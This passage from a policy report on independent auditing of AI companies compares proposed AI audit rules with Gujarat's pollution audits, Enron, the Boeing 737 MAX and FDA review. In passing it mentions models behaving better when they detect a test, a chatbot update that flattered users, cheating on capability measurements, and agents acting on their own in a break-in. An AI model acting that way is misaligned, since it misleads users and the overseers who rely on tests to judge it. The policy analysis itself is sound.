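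Desai's warning that smaller developers could be unable to afford an expensive assurance process applies more to future rules than to these bills. FRONTIER would not require an audit of any company with less than $50 million in revenue over three years, and the Illinois audit applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. A small firm that builds products on someone else's model would have no duties under FRONTIER, though customers might start to demand audits that the law doesn't require.

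Delay is a stronger objection, but its strength depends on the kind of review. FRONTIER doesn't make a company wait for a verifier's approval before launch. A delay of 60 to 90 days, Amodei's figure, would take up most or all of a typical three-month lead, though companies would stay in much the same order if the rule applied to all of them. The delay would still postpone the benefits of better models, including better defences against cyberattacks.

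Nobody can impose the same wait on Chinese developers. Trump told reporters in November, according to Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they don't leave the United States far behind China. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner says better safeguards need not make the country lose the race. According to Epoch AI's June figures, the best model from the Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index was about seven months behind OpenAI's. An audit that runs in parallel would hardly change that gap, but a wait of two or three months for every generation could add up. The lead may also be shorter than seven months, because China's Moonshot ranked third on another measure in July. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against long compulsory delays than against letting auditors read a company's records.

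Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to do the reviews properly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal framework relied on methods that "do not yet exist". Industry critics attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the draft that preceded FRONTIER (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Trump said at the White House that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

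FRONTIER would let each verifier propose its own methods and have the government approve or reject them. This avoids writing today's tests into law, which King considers one of the bill's main strengths. But officials would need enough expertise to recognise a bad method, and the government's testing centre is small and no longer publishes its work. While some methods are still missing, it makes more sense for auditors to begin with questions they can already answer, such as whether a company monitors every test it says it monitors, than to keep them out until the science is complete.

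Giving officials power over releases also has risks. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's treatment of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A Commerce Secretary who could suspend a model might use the power against a company the president disliked. FRONTIER would require written reasons and criteria for lifting a suspension, which is better than what Anthropic got when the government restricted Fable 5, but a political appointee would still make the decision.

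### Is a pledge enough?

The Trump administration prefers cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. In its favor, the accord took effect at once, whereas FRONTIER's verifiers might not begin their reviews until about 18 months after the bill became law. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text leaves room to turn the promises into law later.

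Critics doubt that promises without penalties will change much. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need measurement standards, ways to report failed checks and a rule that companies must fix what the testers find. Otherwise, Bogen warned, reviews could become "a checkbox exercise".

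News published on the day of the signing supported the critics. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. If the report is accurate, some of the blame for the break-in belongs to managers who overrode a warning, rather than to confused communication. OpenAI could have ignored an outside auditor's report too if nobody had the power to make it act.

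Lawsuits might provide some of the missing pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, whose plaintiffs argue that the company can't escape responsibility by saying that its agents acted on their own. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. But Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise.

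The new deadlines make the accord a little less vague. By the new year, anyone will be able to ask whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor. The public will learn much more if each company also publishes its auditor's name and fees, any other work the auditor does for it, and the audit's scope and findings.

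## What independent review has achieved in other industries

By the end of December 2026, each company that signed the White House Accord should have chosen and hired its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat began doing the same in 1996. In 2009, a group of economists and the state's pollution regulator changed the arrangement for about half the factories in two regions and compared the results. Nobody has run an experiment like this on AI companies, so the Gujarat experiment is some of the best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor.

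### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

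The formal rules for auditors were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one would typically have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors business.

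The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
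- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the repeat measurements found 59% above it. Auditors reported most plants as just below the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously good.

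The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more likely to report violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors psychologically cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives made a large difference.

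The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. This result is less certain than the one on honesty because a few extremely dirty plants account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

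The heaviest polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected somebody to act on the reports, which is a bad sign for an AI accord that carries no penalties.

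### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much central payment or random assignment would have achieved alone. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

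Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat package depend on each other. If nobody checks an auditor's work, the auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their work is checked. A fund that paid and assigned AI auditors would copy only half of the package. It would also need people to repeat a share of the auditors' work and a way to reward accuracy.

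The experiment lasted two years, and the people who repeated the measurements might have begun colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. The researchers estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules, leaving the details of fees to later guidelines. A government can evidently run such a system on a large scale, though it would take another study to show that auditors remain as honest as they were in the experiment.

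### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The American energy company Enron hid enormous debts and collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen therefore risked losing about twice its audit fee if it upset Enron, and it sometimes audited work it had helped to design. The scandal also destroyed Andersen, so having a reputation to protect had not been enough to keep it careful. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, which sells AI consulting, raises a similar concern.

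Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the basic conflict of interest remains. Congress left out a requirement that companies change auditors regularly, which three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported. The board's record therefore shows what inspecting auditors can achieve while that conflict remains.

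Inspections reached different companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used these differences to show that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the new oversight applied, apparently because they trusted the figures more. *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), a researcher's summary of their own study, linked the inspections to easier access to outside finance and more investment.

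More frequent inspection also seems to help. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares small and midsize audit firms that the board inspects every year with those it inspects every three years. The firms inspected yearly did better audits and charged more. They also have more public clients, so they may differ in other ways, although the researchers tried to account for this.

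None of these studies counts the frauds that inspections prevented, and investors might trust the accounts more than they should. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes. They cite Wirecard, a German payments company whose auditors failed for years to discover that much of the cash it reported didn't exist. An AI company that set out to deceive its auditor might well succeed too.

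Oversight bodies also need political support to last. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that audit quality improved again in its 2025 inspections (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Yet it has proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it also planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors, which a later government could also weaken.

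### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. These employees' job was to represent the regulator, but they worked for managers who wanted the plane finished on schedule. In internal surveys, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA's key certification engineers later said they had not known of the change.

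The FAA had sensible reasons to delegate certification work to Boeing. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone, the FAA couldn't match their salaries, and commercial aviation had become very safe under this system. Delegation failed when the FAA no longer understood a critical part of the aircraft well enough to question what Boeing told it. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

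Safety staff at AI companies also review products that their managers want to launch, usually without any regulator to report to. Brundage and colleagues cite the government's trouble hiring experts as a reason to use private auditors under public supervision. But the 737 MAX case supports paying the regulator's engineers more just as well, and Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron shows that private auditors can fail too. Whether reviewers work for the state seems to matter less than whether they understand the product and can object to it without risking their careers.

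### Drug approval and the cost of delay

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. This rule is much stricter than anything in the American AI laws or bills, which let a developer launch a model without waiting for approval.

The FDA's review of thalidomide shows how much harm such a system can prevent. The sedative was already on sale in Europe when its American distributor applied for approval in 1960. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and was still asking for more when doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but the United States had only 17 known cases, most of them caused by samples the distributor had given out for testing. West Germany, with less than a third of America's population, had thousands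 of cases, so Kelsey probably spared thousands of American children.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve thalidomide. The law required the company to show that the drug was safe, so she didn't have to prove that it was dangerous. The European Commission, by contrast, has to find a serious risk before it can order an AI model off the market.

Waiting for approval also harms people, because some patients die before a useful drug reaches them. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimates that a 1992 law that sped up reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to new drugs. Its upper limit for the harm is about 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that the FDA approved under the law and companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even the lowest estimate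 of the benefit is more than twice this upper limit.

That is an argument for speeding up reviews, not abolishing them. The law made reviews faster by charging drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the FDA still examined every drug. Critics worry that the fees make the agency too eager to please the industry, but a company can't choose its reviewer or withhold the fee over an unfavorable decision. If a shortage of staff causes most of the delay in reviewing AI models, charging AI companies similar fees to hire more reviewers might reduce it.

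The losses from delaying an AI model are harder to estimate. Delaying a slightly better chatbot by a month would probably harm few people, but the same delay to a model that finds security flaws could leave hospitals open to attack. Philipson and colleagues could use each drug's sales to estimate its value, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that any similar estimate would be mostly guesswork.

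### How far the comparison with AI holds

The conflict of interest carries over to AI most directly, because AI companies also choose their reviewers and control what they see.

Brundage and colleagues draw on a wider survey that includes food, consumer products and computer security, and they don't present any industry as a model to copy in full. Aviation and food became safer for many reasons, including lawsuits, better technology and the need to keep customers, so their good records don't show how much outside review contributed. The Gujarat experiment largely avoids this problem because chance decided which plants got the new system.

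AI products also change much faster than most of the products in these examples. A pill's ingredients stay the same from year to year, and an aircraft maker needs permission for a major design change, but a developer can alter a chatbot several times in a month. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem, because a large company makes thousands of transactions a day. They check samples and test internal controls, such as who can approve a payment. An AI auditor could check who can approve a change to a model and which tests the change must pass first, which would have been useful before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made its chatbot flatter users.

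AI's lack of agreed standards is a more serious difference. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an established way to measure it, so a second team could repeat a reading and show that the first was wrong. Nobody has set a legal limit for sycophancy or deception. Even METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. A bonus for accuracy makes little sense when experts can't agree on the right answer. It could work for narrower questions, such as whether a filter was on or whether the company ran the tests it reported.

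There are also very few qualified AI auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and more wanted to join the new system than it needed. An AI lottery could choose only between METR, Apollo Research and a handful of others, some of which would already have worked for the company being audited. Demand can create more auditors over time. Brundage and colleagues point out that UL, an American testing organisation, now has its safety mark on 22 billion products a year, though it took many decades to develop its methods. For complicated work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, to allow time to learn how the company works. That seems sensible for AI too.

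A factory can pollute less on the day of an inspection, much as a model can behave better when it detects a test. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to turn on their pollution controls. The repeat visits were unannounced. It is harder to test a model by surprise, because it can pick up clues from the test itself.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody may know which harms to measure. Gujarat's auditors had a list of pollutants, but no list of AI risks in 2024 would have been complete. The same problem arose in China's 2008 milk scandal, when producers added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk to make its protein content look higher in standard tests. Those tests didn't screen for melamine, and thousands of babies were hospitalised.

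In computer security, companies pay experts to break into their systems by any route they can find, a practice called penetration testing. These testers look for weaknesses that nobody has listed, and a similar team could have asked Grok to undress the person in a photograph before the public did. Brundage and colleagues note, however, that such attacks can prove a defence is weak but not that it is strong.
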